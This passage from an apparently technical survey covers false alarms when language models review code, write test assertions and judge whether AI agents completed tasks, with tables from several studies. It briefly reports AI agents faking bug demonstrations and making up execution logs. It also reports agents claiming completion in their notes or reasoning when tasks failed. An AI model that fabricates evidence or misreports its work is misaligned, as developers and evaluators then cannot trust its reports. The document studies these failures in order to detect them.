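For example, a judge might wrongly report that a correct leap-year function, which returns `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`, mishandles century years. Its proposed replacement applies the same rule in a different order. It returns `true` for multiples of 400, `false` for other multiples of 100, and otherwise checks whether 4 divides the year. When tested on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, both versions return `false`, `true`, `false` and `true`, so the filter overturns the rejection.

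Changes to this example would lead to the other rows. If the judge had proposed `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0`, the fix would have failed on 2000, and the filter would again have accepted the original. If the original had been `y % 4 == 0`, it would have failed on 1900 while the first fix passed, so the filter would have kept the rejection. If GPT-4o had written a test that expects an error for the year 0, both versions would have failed.

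The table shows averages over five models. The missed-fault averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Benchmark | False alarm rate, before and after | Missed-fault rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter accepts a few more buggy programs because tests can be too shallow to expose a fault. Suppose the original leap-year check is `y % 4 == 0` and the tests use only 2023 and 2024. The judge correctly reports that the code treats 1900 as a leap year, and writes a correct fix. Both versions pass with the same outputs, so the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the faulty program. On QuixBugs, whose tests Jin and Chen describe as often shallow, the missed-fault rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, or one program out of 40,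 for four of the five models.

Changes of about one point mean little here. The filter never turns an acceptance into a rejection, so it cannot lower the missed-fault rate. Gemini's rate fell anyway on HumanEval and MBPP, so the runs before and after must have differed in some other way.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment supplied reference tests, which reviewers of new code often don't have. The correct programs were the benchmarks' own solutions, so running the benchmarks' tests without any model would have cleared nearly all of them. After filtering, the judges still rejected 16–29% of correct programs, probably because the judge gave no usable fix or the correct program failed one of GPT-4o's tests.

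GPT-4o can also write a test for the same false requirement that the judge applied. If the judge wrongly requires an error for negative years and GPT-4o tests for one, the original program fails the test, the fixed version passes, and the filter accepts the false alarm as a real failure. This seems especially likely when GPT-4o is also the judge.

A team without reference tests can still do a differential run, which means running the original program and the fix on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. If they agree on a wide range of inputs, the comparison gives no evidence that the judge's objection matters. If they disagree, the team can ask someone who knows the requirement a specific question, such as whether `isLeapYear(-4)` should raise an error. Jin and Chen did not test the filter without reference tests, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would remain.

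### Finding out how an alarm fired

If a generated test reports a failure, the program has already run, but the test may have reported it for a reason its author didn't intend. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a tool called TransFuzz, which looks for silent bugs. These bugs produce wrong results without a crash or an error message, and there is usually no general oracle for them.

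TransFuzz starts from bugs that developers have already fixed. A model extracts the conditions that triggered an old bug and the check that would have caught it, then adapts both to a function that does something similar. The resulting test prints "BUG FOUND" if its check fires.

The tool then adds print statements to each test that raises an alarm. They record each variable's first value, any exceptions the test catches, and the separate parts of each condition. The resulting log shows which condition raised the alarm and what values led to it. A model uses the log in three checks, and an alarm has to pass all of them.

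The log from a test run can show whether an alarm came from the same symptom as the old bug. PyTorch's `torch.clamp`, which limits numbers to a range, once returned an empty result when the caller gave neither limit. TransFuzz adapted this bug into a test for `torch.clip`. The test raised an alarm if the result was empty or if a particular error message appeared, and the log showed that the error message had triggered it. Raising that error was the correct behaviour after the fix, so the alarm was false.

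Some alarms are false because even a correct function would fail the check. An old bug made the result of `torch.mul`, which multiplies, depend on the order of its inputs. TransFuzz then checked whether `torch.fmod`, which gives the remainder of a division, returned the same result when its inputs were swapped. A correct `torch.fmod` would fail this check, since 5 divided by 3 leaves 2 and 3 divided by 5 leaves 3.

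The third check is whether the reason the old behaviour was a bug still applies. `torch.argmax` returns the position of the largest value. That position has no gradient (a measure of how the output changes with the input), so marking the result as having one was a bug. `torch.amax` returns the largest value, which does have a gradient, so that reason doesn't apply.

In the `torch.clip` case, the log showed what had happened. The other two alarms were false because of what the functions are meant to do, so the log alone could not have shown that they were false.

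Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of this validation on a set of difficult alarms from an early version of the tool. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 21 real bugs, although the paper gives 22.

| What the model used | False alarms kept, of 56 | Real bugs dismissed, of 21 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test code and output | 36 | 5 | 30.8% |
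| Test code and instrumented log | 16 | 11 | 38.5% |
| Log and all three checks | 10 | 2 | 65.5% |

With the log alone, the model raised fewer than half as many false alarms but dismissed twice as many real bugs. Adding the three checks recovered most of those bugs and removed a few more false alarms. This suggests that even with a detailed log, a model still needs a standard for what counts as a bug. However, the researchers chose the cases by hand, only to compare methods. The full version also makes many more model calls, which may account for some of the improvement.

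On a current version of PyTorch, TransFuzz found 31 previously unknown silent bugs, and 71.4% of its reports were real. The paper uses "false positive rate" for the 28.6% of reports that were wrong, but this is not the same as a false alarm rate.

One of the false reports concerned a function that gave different gradients in compiled and ordinary mode. The difference was consistent, the report passed every check, and PyTorch's developers first marked it as high priority. Everyone agreed on what the program had done, but the developers needed several rounds of discussion to decide that the behavior was an acceptable numerical difference caused by compiler optimizations, not a fault.

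### Requiring a demonstration for every bug

A stricter rule is to ignore any claimed bug that comes without a program, command or input that triggers it, which security researchers call a proof of concept. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that tries to produce a proof of concept for each report and rejects the report if it can't.

The obvious danger is that a model asked for a demonstration will produce something that only looks like one. Zhao and colleagues describe several kinds:

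- a separate program that imitates the faulty code without running the real system
- a script that calls internal functions with data they would never receive in normal use
- a run that fails with an error unrelated to the bug
- an execution log that the model made up

AnyPoC divides the work among three agents to prevent this. The analyser first checks the report against the source code and documentation. One report about Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer was undefined behaviour in Rust. The analyser confirmed that the code could do this, but rejected the report because the rule had changed between versions of Rust's documentation.

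The generator then writes a demonstration and tries it until the bug appears, though it may instead stop and report the reason. When it reports that it has finished, a second prompt tells it to run the demonstration again and save the logs. Zhao and colleagues added this step because the generator sometimes stopped without running the demonstration properly.

Last, the checker receives the report, the demonstration and the logs, but not the generator's reasoning. It first decides what signal would show the bug, such as a particular error. Then it copies the files into a fresh environment and runs them. It has instructions to trust its own run over the generator's logs. It also rejects demonstrations that depend on unrealistic settings.

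A demonstration can be valid without a crash. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, AnyPoC found a conversion that always fell back to a slower method for certain text values. The output was correct, so a test that checked only the output would have passed. The demonstration timed 200,000 conversions of two values. The conversions took 165 milliseconds for one value and 5 milliseconds for the other.

Zhao and colleagues compared AnyPoC with two general coding agents on 96 real and 96 false bug reports from seven large systems. Each version of AnyPoC used the same model as the agent above it in the table. The researchers checked the demonstrations by hand.

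| Agent | False reports rejected | Real bugs with a valid demonstration | Real bugs with an invalid demonstration | Real bugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 | 51 | 2 |
| AnyPoC with Claude | 82 | 62 | 6 | 28 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 | 40 | 9 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 | 61 | 2 | 33 |

The coding agents offered a demonstration for most false reports, so simply asking for one is a poor filter. AnyPoC rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports, but also about a third of the real bugs.

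The choice of false reports could have favoured AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of them. The other 48 came from public bug trackers, and AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of those, so the selection doesn't explain its success.

Most of these rejections came from reading the code and documentation carefully, before anything was run. On average, the analyser accounted for 72% of the rejected false reports, the generator for 21% and the checker for 7%. Execution removed some of the weak claims that survived the reading stage. The version that used Codex rejected more reports at that stage, which saved money but also discarded more real bugs.

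AnyPoC cost $5.02 per report with Claude and $2.61 with Codex, about twice as much as a single run of an ordinary agent. Running Claude Code twice cost nearly as much as AnyPoC with Claude, but left people with 366 demonstrations to inspect instead of 82.

In a larger search of 12 systems, an LLM produced about 2,700 candidate reports. With AnyPoC's help, three researchers identified 121 new bugs among them. Developers confirmed 108, fixed 92 and added 46 of the demonstrations to their own test suites. They classified the behaviour in two other reports as intended, although both reports had working demonstrations.

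### When the failure does not reappear

Failing to reproduce a reported failure is stronger evidence of a false alarm for some programs than for others. The result of `isLeapYear` depends only on its input, so one call can refute a claim about its result for 1900. A program that uses the network, the clock or random numbers may fail on one run and pass on the next. Tests that do this without any change to the code are called flaky.

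If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each run, independently, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 passes in a row, a developer can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A failure that occurs on average once in 200 runs has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

Even this calculation assumes that the developer's machine behaves like the one where the failure occurred. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, reran 137 tests that earlier researchers had confirmed as flaky. They planned 100 ordinary runs of each test and 100 under heavy processor and memory load. Only 62 tests (45.3%) both passed and failed at least once. Another 61 passed every time, so anyone relying on those runs would have wrongly called them stable. Most of the rest did not complete enough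 runs.

One test started a timer, waited a second and checked that the timer was accurate to 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 ordinary runs but failed 6 of 100 under load. In another test, a program made two web requests and checked that a recorder had captured both. This test never failed in ordinary runs, but failed 51 times under load because the check often ran before the recorder had finished.

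Adding load is therefore worth trying when an alarm involves timing, but overall it exposed about as many flaky tests as ordinary reruns did (51 versus 49). Many of the other flaky tests depended on random numbers or outside servers, which a busy processor doesn't affect. Leal and colleagues also ran each test alone, while the original researchers had run whole suites, so some failures may occur only when other tests run too.

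Real bugs can also be hard to reproduce for reasons other than chance. Rahman and colleagues studied 576 reports that developers of Firefox and Eclipse, a programming environment, had closed because they couldn't reproduce the problem. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Reason | Firefox | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of a known bug, possibly already fixed | 27% | 31% |
| Intermittent failure | 26% | 3% |
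| Not a bug, such as a missing feature or a wrong setting | 5% | 22% |
| Reporter misunderstood the expected behaviour | 5% | 9% |
| Missing information | 2% | 14% |

Only the third and fourth rows clearly describe false alarms, and together they make up about 10% of the Firefox cases and 31% of the Eclipse cases. The shares would probably be higher for alarms from an LLM, because a person usually reports something that happened, while an LLM's report may describe a failure that never occurred. Still, a tool that closes every alarm it can't reproduce will close many real ones. AnyPoC rejected 19 or 21 of the 48 real bugs that people had reported, depending on the model.

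A developer should first check that the run used the same version, settings and data as the original, and that it reached the code in question. If it did both and the program gave the expected result, the alarm is probably false, or certainly false if only the input can affect the result. If the program gave the expected result but the run failed either check, the developer should label the failure "not reproduced".

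The reproducing test may itself be flaky. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a static check that flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky at a higher rate than human-written ones (0.435 against 0.301), partly because agents handled random values and files carelessly. Some teams run each generated test several times before they trust it, and *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes one that used five runs. Five runs can easily miss infrequent failures, since a test that fails one time in ten will still pass all five 59% of the time.

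Some alarms concern conditions that are hard for a tester to create, such as rare hardware states. A tool can instead analyse the code for many possible inputs at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents Evident, a tool in which a model builds a small harness around the suspicious code, and a program analyser called Eva checks whether the reported error can occur there. With GPT-5.5, Evident removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Some false alarms remained because Eva could not prove that a safety check already in the code ruled out the error.

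## Model-written assertions and the gap between actual and intended behaviour

An executed assertion reads the program's actual result, so the part more likely to be wrong is the expected value. In a small study, *Nexus* (2025), which presents a tool for writing test oracles, traced the cause of every incorrect test that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for tasks from seven benchmarks. On each benchmark, about 80% or more of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an unsuitable input.

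### How a model writes an assertion

A unit test consists of an oracle and a prefix, which sets up the situation and calls the program. In *TOGLL*, Hossain and Dwyer (2024) distinguish assertion oracles, which check a result, from exception oracles, which expect an error. For example, if a prefix tries to remove an item from an empty stack, an exception oracle fails the test unless the program raises an exception.

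Many tools write the test prefix with a conventional generator such as EvoSuite, which searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible. The model then receives the prefix with some context and adds the check. The context usually includes the code being tested, as it does in 75% of the 20 LLM-based approaches that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) compares.

EvoSuite can write assertions without a model by running the program and recording the results, but these assertions can only catch later regressions. A model could do better, because it can use names, comments and general knowledge to infer what a method is for.

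### How a correct program fails the test

Suppose `leapYearsBetween(start, end)` counts the leap years from `start` to `end`, inclusive. For the years 1896 to 1904, a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, counts 1896, 1900 and 1904, and writes `assertEquals(3, leapYearsBetween(1896, 1904))`. But 1900 was not a leap year, so a correct program returns 2, and the test reports a failure whose only cause is the wrong expected value, 3.

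Hossain and Dwyer looked at a sample of their own tool's false alarms and found that many contained numeric literals. They suspect that assertions relating several variables or results are safer. For example, a model can assert that the number of leap years in 1896–1904 equals the number in 1896–1899 plus the number in 1900–1904 without knowing any of the three numbers. This avoids a false alarm from a wrong expected count, but it also misses the fault in a program that treats 1900 as a leap year, because that program's counts still add up (3 = 1 + 2).

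An assertion can also require an order that nobody specified. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function, which may return items with equal keys in any order unless the specification defines one.

Models also invent exceptions in assertions, as they do when they review code. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation* (Molinelli, 2025) gives an example from a Java library for CSV files. The documentation of a method that prints table headers mentions an error if the database result is already closed. GPT-4o added that the result must not be null and that a null result causes a particular exception, but the documentation contains neither rule.

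### How often it happens

The best-known early figures come from TOGA, a neural tool from 2022, and its successor TOGLL. Hossain and Dwyer built TOGLL by training a small code model with 110 million parameters on assertions from EvoSuite. They ran its oracles on stable releases with no known bugs from 25 Java projects and counted every failure as a false alarm.

| Tool | False alarm rate, assertions | False alarm rate, exception oracles |
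|---|---|---|
| TOGA | 47% | 81% |
| TOGLL (2024) | 25% | 7% |

TOGA filled templates with frequently used constants, so the literal was often wrong. Hossain and Dwyer attribute much of the improvement on exceptions to the use of documentation, since Java's documentation comments typically list the conditions under which a method throws an exception.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested general-purpose and code models on 24 of the same 25 projects. Each model wrote one assertion per test prefix, with the whole class in the prompt. The last column is calculated from the published compilation and pass rates.

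| Model | Assertions that compiled | Compiled assertions that failed on correct code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.9% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 17.9% |
| Codestral | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5% | 27.9% |

The rates varied greatly with the context given in the prompt. With only the method and the test prefix, DeepSeek V3 had a rate of 26% and GPT-4o mini 25%, close to TOGLL's.

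All these counts assume that the program is right whenever it disagrees with an assertion. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues checked this assumption by hand on a small scale in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*. They used tests that developers had written after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. In four projects, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 79 assertions, of which 32 did not compile, 39 passed and 8 failed. All the passing assertions were right and all the failing ones were wrong, so 17% of the assertions that compiled were false alarms.

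A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better on the harder task of writing whole tests for three large Python libraries. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), between 28% and 54% of its tests failed on the correct code, depending on the library. These rates aren't directly comparable with those above, because a test with several assertions fails if any one of them does, and because the model had seen a deliberately faulty version of the code. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

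### Discarding the assertions that fail

The usual way to reduce false alarms is execution-based filtering, which runs each assertion on the current program and either discards those that fail or has the model rewrite them until they pass. If the program is correct and behaves the same on every run, this removes all false alarms.

Now suppose the program is faulty and `isLeapYear` simply returns `y % 4 == 0`. A model proposes three assertions:

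| Assertion | Correct? | Result on the faulty program | Filter | Result after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` | Yes | Fails | Discards it | Would have passed |
| `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` | No | Passes | Keeps it | Fails |
| `assertTrue(isLeapYear(2024))` | Yes | Passes | Keeps it | Passes |

The filter discards the only assertion that reveals the fault and keeps one that passes only while the fault remains. When a developer later adds the century rule, the remaining assertion fails even though the program is now correct. The filter has only delayed this false alarm, which may lead the developer to conclude that the fix broke something.

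### Why a passing run cannot validate an expectation

The example follows from a general argument:

1. Running a program on an input reveals what the program does with that input.
2. An expected value is correct if it matches what the program should do with that input.
3. What a program does and what it should do can differ. When they differ, the program has a fault.
4. A passing assertion therefore shows that the expectation agrees with the program, but not that either is right. A failing one shows that they disagree, but not which is wrong.

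So execution alone cannot validate an expectation, though a team may have other good reasons to believe that the program is right. In a stable release, most failing assertions are probably wrong, as the hand check of 79 assertions suggests. The assumption that the program is right is weakest for newly written code, which is usually what a team wants to test.

If regression tests only have to detect later changes, as a defender of filtering could argue, then a later failure shows only that the behaviour has changed. When a tool reports that failure as a bug, the report goes beyond the evidence from the test.

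Compiling and running the tests can still remove some bad assertions without any assumption about what is correct. An assertion that doesn't compile is useless whatever the program should do, and one that passes on some runs and fails on others is unreliable.

### Whether models copy what the code does

Even without a filter, a model that reads faulty code may assume the code behaves as intended. The 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues tested this by showing models the same correct assertion with either the original code or a slightly altered, faulty version. In both cases, the right answer was that the assertion is correct.

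| Model | Accepted the correct assertion, original code | Accepted it, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

In one case, the correct assertion expected the largest integer that Java can store. The model rejected it and gave −2 as the correct return value, which it had inferred from the faulty code.

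Copying doesn't fully explain the older models' low figures, because they sometimes judged an assertion true but rejected it as too trivial to be useful. The drop between the columns is better evidence of copying, because only the code changed. GPT-5 mini had the highest acceptance rate on original code and also the largest drop. This may be because it is better at working out what code does. If so, a stronger model could copy faults more faithfully.

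Telling GPT-4o mini that the code might be buggy made little difference, but descriptive names mattered more. A test name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` shows what the test's author expected. When the researchers replaced such names with generic ones like `test0` and `var0`, the model's accuracy on correct assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. Automatically generated tests usually have generic names.

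Judging an assertion is a different task from writing one. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect on written tests. Five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, first wrote programs for Python tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept at most one program per task, and only programs that gave wrong results but passed at least half of the reference tests. The same models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

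Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. When the prompt already included the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points.

Asking the models to summarise the code, reason step by step or verify their own tests did not close the gap. A lack of tests did not explain it either, because some of the less successful prompts produced more tests with similar coverage. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to trigger the faulty behaviour, yet they detected the most faults, probably because their assertions were better.

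A study of real bugs found more favourable results. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* took 36 bugs from open-source Java projects, removed the assertions from the tests that had exposed them, and had GPT-4o mini and StarCoder write new ones. With the whole faulty class in the prompt, 71% of the resulting tests correctly failed on the faulty version.

These models clearly did not just copy the code, but they had a good deal of help. Developers had already chosen inputs that expose the bug, which a test generator would not have, and the surrounding text often revealed the intended behaviour. In one project, a comment said the code made a "deep copy" of a list of permitted web page elements, meaning a copy that shares nothing with the original, but the faulty code let the two share data. The test changed the original and then examined the copy, so the comment and the test together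 made the right answer fairly plain.

Of the new tests, 76% compiled and only 58% passed on the corrected version, so about 24% of those that compiled would have raised a false alarm after the fix.

### Tests generated for faulty pull requests

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* follows such assertions through the history of real projects. It uses 145 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers review before merging them, from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The experiment had four steps:

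1. A program made small artificial changes to the code in each pull request, 60,780 in total.
2. The researchers kept a change only if the project's own tests missed it and a model managed to write a test that detected it within eight attempts. Each remaining version had a fault that a project could plausibly merge.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.
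4. The researchers ran each test on the faulty version and on the correct one.

They also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which ordinary tools would discard.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
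| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary filter keeps the tests that pass on the faulty code. Across the three projects, it would keep 11,027 tests, of which 2,482 (23%) enforce the fault, and discard 5,389, including all 626 that reveal the fault.

Tool builders filter failing tests because most of the failures can be false alarms. By the same numbers, if a tool had reported every failing test as a bug, only 12% of its reports would have been correct, even though every version contained a fault. Most real code changes are sound, so precision would usually be even lower in practice. Meta has the same problem with tests designed to fail on a code change. However, the 12% figure may be too low, because the model had spent up to six turns trying to make each test pass and may have rewritten some that originally revealed the fault.

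In one SciPy example, the artificial fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expected this error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3–9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A generated test that expects a surprising exception is therefore worth checking, although fault-enforcing tests outnumbered revealing ones even when the researchers excluded all such tests.

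Later development rarely corrected the tests. The researchers carried 2,480 fault-test pairs forward through later pull requests. By the end of the recorded history, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault, and most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but only 6% of the Qiskit pairs and 8% of the pandas pairs.

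These proportions may not carry over to real bugs, since small artificial changes can be unrealistic, and a stronger model might notice more of them. But a filter that accepts only passing tests will reject any test that reveals a fault, however strong the model that wrote it.

### Expectations from requirements and documentation

The most direct remedy is to write the assertion from a description of the intended behaviour and keep the implementation out of the prompt. The 25% against 14% result in the 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues supports this. Even when the researchers made the descriptions in the MBPP benchmark vaguer or removed details, tests written from the descriptions alone detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code. These figures don't count false alarms, which a vague description could well increase.

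Some tools already derive assertions without access to the implementation. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes one, AugmenTest, which uses documentation and developers' comments instead.

Hiding the code has a cost, because the model still has to know how to call it. In the study of 36 Java bugs, 49% of the tests compiled when the model saw only the test prefix, compared with 76% when it saw the whole class. Hossain and Dwyer's results suggest a compromise. They trained seven small models with different information in the prompt and counted how often each reproduced the expected oracle:

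| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test prefix | 55% |
| Prefix and documentation | 64% |
| Prefix, documentation and method signature | 75% |
| Prefix and complete method | 77% |

The signature gives the method's name, parameters and return type. Giving the model the signature and documentation was nearly as useful as giving it the complete method, and doesn't expose it to faulty logic. However, the expected oracles came from EvoSuite, so the experiment measured agreement with the existing programs, not the ability to find faults in them.

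Incomplete documentation, such as a leap-year rule that omits century years, can cause false alarms. When the documentation doesn't cover a case, the model has to infer the intended behaviour and may invent an exception.

Documentation can also be out of date. Suppose `nextLeapYear` is documented as returning −1 for invalid input, but the developers have since decided that it should raise an error. An assertion based on the old text will fail even though the program does what they want. This false alarm is still more useful than one based on a model's guess, because a developer can compare the documentation with the code and correct whichever is wrong.

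The quality of the text also matters. The 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues cites earlier work in which developer-written documentation improved oracle accuracy by up to 20%, and model-written documentation by about 10%. Long comments with little content did not help. Documentation that a model writes from faulty code is especially risky because it may describe the fault as intended behaviour.

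### Constraining what the model can write

Another approach restricts the model's output with fixed rules. Molinelli calls it neurosymbolic because it combines a neural network with symbolic program analysis. The dissertation's tool TRATTO turns documentation comments into general conditions that a method must satisfy, as follows:

1. A trained version of Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the comment supports any condition at all.
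2. If it does, ordinary code lists every symbol that could legally come next. After a number, for example, it allows `<=` but not an operator that only works on objects.
3. The model chooses one symbol from the list. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the condition is complete.

Molinelli compared TRATTO with GPT-4o and with Jdoctor, an older tool that uses only rules. The test set had 389 conditions that a tool should find and 496 cases in which it should write nothing.

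| Tool | Correct conditions | Wrong or unwarranted conditions | Missed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRATTO | 186 | 72 | 169 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 217 | 701 | 26 | 24% |
| Jdoctor | 58 | 35 | 312 | 62% |

TRATTO wrote about a tenth as many bad conditions as GPT-4o, but it missed nearly half of the good ones. The middle column includes conditions that are true but incomplete, so it isn't a count of false alarms. For example, a condition that requires only that a result is not null, when it must also be positive, would miss faults but would not reject correct code.

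The symbolic rules probably account for only part of TRATTO's advantage. On a separate set of examples, TRATTO's model without the rules was right in 63% of cases, compared with 69% for the full tool. TRATTO's training also included more than 10,000 examples of comments that support no condition, while GPT-4o had no comparable training for this task.

A second tool, TRACTO, writes ordinary assertions with concrete values. Of its assertions, 80% compiled and 59% passed, compared with 73% and 51% for a trained model without symbolic rules. If both percentages are shares of all assertions, about 26% of TRACTO's compiled assertions failed, compared with 30% for the other model. The rules helped assertions compile more than they helped compiled assertions pass. TRACTO matched the developers' assertions less often than the other model did (20% against 33%), partly because it stops when its rules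 detect a problem.

This limit is expected, because a rule can establish that `leapYearsBetween` returns an integer, which makes comparing it with 3 legal, but not that the correct result is 2.

### Using an earlier version as the reference

A tool can also take the expected behaviour from the previous version of the program. If an assertion passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the change has altered the behaviour.

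The pull request study suggests that a differential run would expose many fault-enforcing tests. The researchers ran these tests on the code from before each pull request. Where a comparison was possible, 99.8% of the tests required behaviour that the old code did not have, so a differential run would have shown that the behaviour was new.

A difference in behaviour before and after a pull request does not show that the new behaviour is wrong, because pull requests are supposed to change something. *RippleGUItester* compares two versions, and 17 of its false alarms were changes that the developers had intended. Someone still has to check each difference against the purpose of the change.

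Comparing a function with an earlier version doesn't reveal a fault that both versions share. If `isLeapYear` has never had a century rule, both versions return `true` for 1900 and the comparison finds no difference. If the new version adds the rule, the comparison reports the correction as a regression. A new function has no earlier version to compare with.

Experiments can hide this difficulty because researchers usually have a version of the code they know to be correct, unlike a team testing new code. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) reports a similar criticism of TOGA, whose evaluation generated test prefixes from correct versions of the programs.

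## Judging whether an AI agent failed its task

When the system under test is an AI agent, the oracle decides whether the agent completed its task, such as booking a restaurant table. A false alarm is a completed task that the oracle reports as failed. False alarms make the agent look worse than it is, and if developers train the agent on these verdicts, it gets no reward for work it did correctly.

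Evaluators mostly use either a transcript judge or a final-state check. A transcript judge is a language model that reads a record of the run, such as the agent's messages, actions and screenshots. A final-state check is a script that inspects part of the environment after the run, such as a database row, a file or a device setting. They differ in the same way that an LLM judge differs from an executed assertion.

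In this field, "positive" usually means that the agent succeeded, so a "false negative" is a false alarm and a "false positive" is a missed fault. Papers also divide by different totals. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 9.3% false negatives for its judge, which is 14 wrong rejections out of all 150 runs. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a false-negative rate of 5.2%, which is 25 full successes among the 480 runs its judge rejected, so the precision of its rejections was 94.8%. A false alarm rate would instead divide the wrong rejections by the number of successful runs. If half of the 150 runs in *StructAgent* had succeeded, its judge's false alarm rate would be 14 out of 75, or 19%.

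### A booking that the last screen does not show

Suppose an agent has to book a table for two on Friday at 7 pm.

1. The agent fills in the form and clicks "Confirm".
2. The website shows a booking number.
3. The agent clicks the restaurant's logo, which opens the home page, and stops. Its closing message is "I entered your details for Friday at 7 pm."

| Evidence | What it contains | Likely verdict |
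|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | A home page with no booking | Failed (false alarm) |
| Closing message | Details entered, no mention of a booking | Failed (false alarm) |
| All screenshots and actions | The page with the booking number | Completed |
| Restaurant's database | A row with the right date, time and party size | Completed |

A judge with the complete record can still raise a false alarm if it accepts only one way of completing the task. For example, it may reject a successful run because the agent reached the form through a search engine instead of the site's menu.

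The complete record can also make a failed run look successful. If the agent had later cancelled the booking, the record would still contain the screenshot with the booking number. Reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked whether a completed state lasted until the end of the run. They gave most weight to the state of the environment and least to the agent's own notes, because some failed agents had noted high completion despite a missing click or an unsaved form.

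In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges improve when they see more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the runs using several existing methods and a new one, VAGEN, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human-checked labels. Each cell below gives the false alarm rate (100% minus the published recall), then an approximate missed-fault rate calculated from the other published figures.

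| Evidence | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 27.2% / 23% | 47.1% / 10% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 11.8% / 25% | 20.6% / 10% |
| Last 15 screenshots, actions and the agent's text | 10.5% / 24% | 23.1% / 11% |
| Any screenshot and the live machine (VAGEN) | 4.8% / 12% | 9.9% / 5% |

Giving the judge more screenshots cut the false alarm rate by more than half but hardly changed the missed-fault rate. Only the judge with access to the live machine did much better on both. The methods used different prompts, so the evidence each judge saw may not explain the whole difference.

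Giving the judge the agent's text helped slightly on Claude's runs but made the judge worse on UI-TARS's runs. Cui and colleagues attribute this to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning. VAGEN therefore starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans. If these are inconclusive, VAGEN checks earlier screenshots, then runs commands or operates the interface itself. Because these actions can alter the evidence, the researchers recommend a sandbox with limited permissions.

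### Similar agreement, opposite errors

The usual measure of a transcript judge is how often it agrees with people. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, together with a judge called WebJudge. The judge works in three steps:

1. It lists the key requirements in the task description.
2. It scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the best ones.
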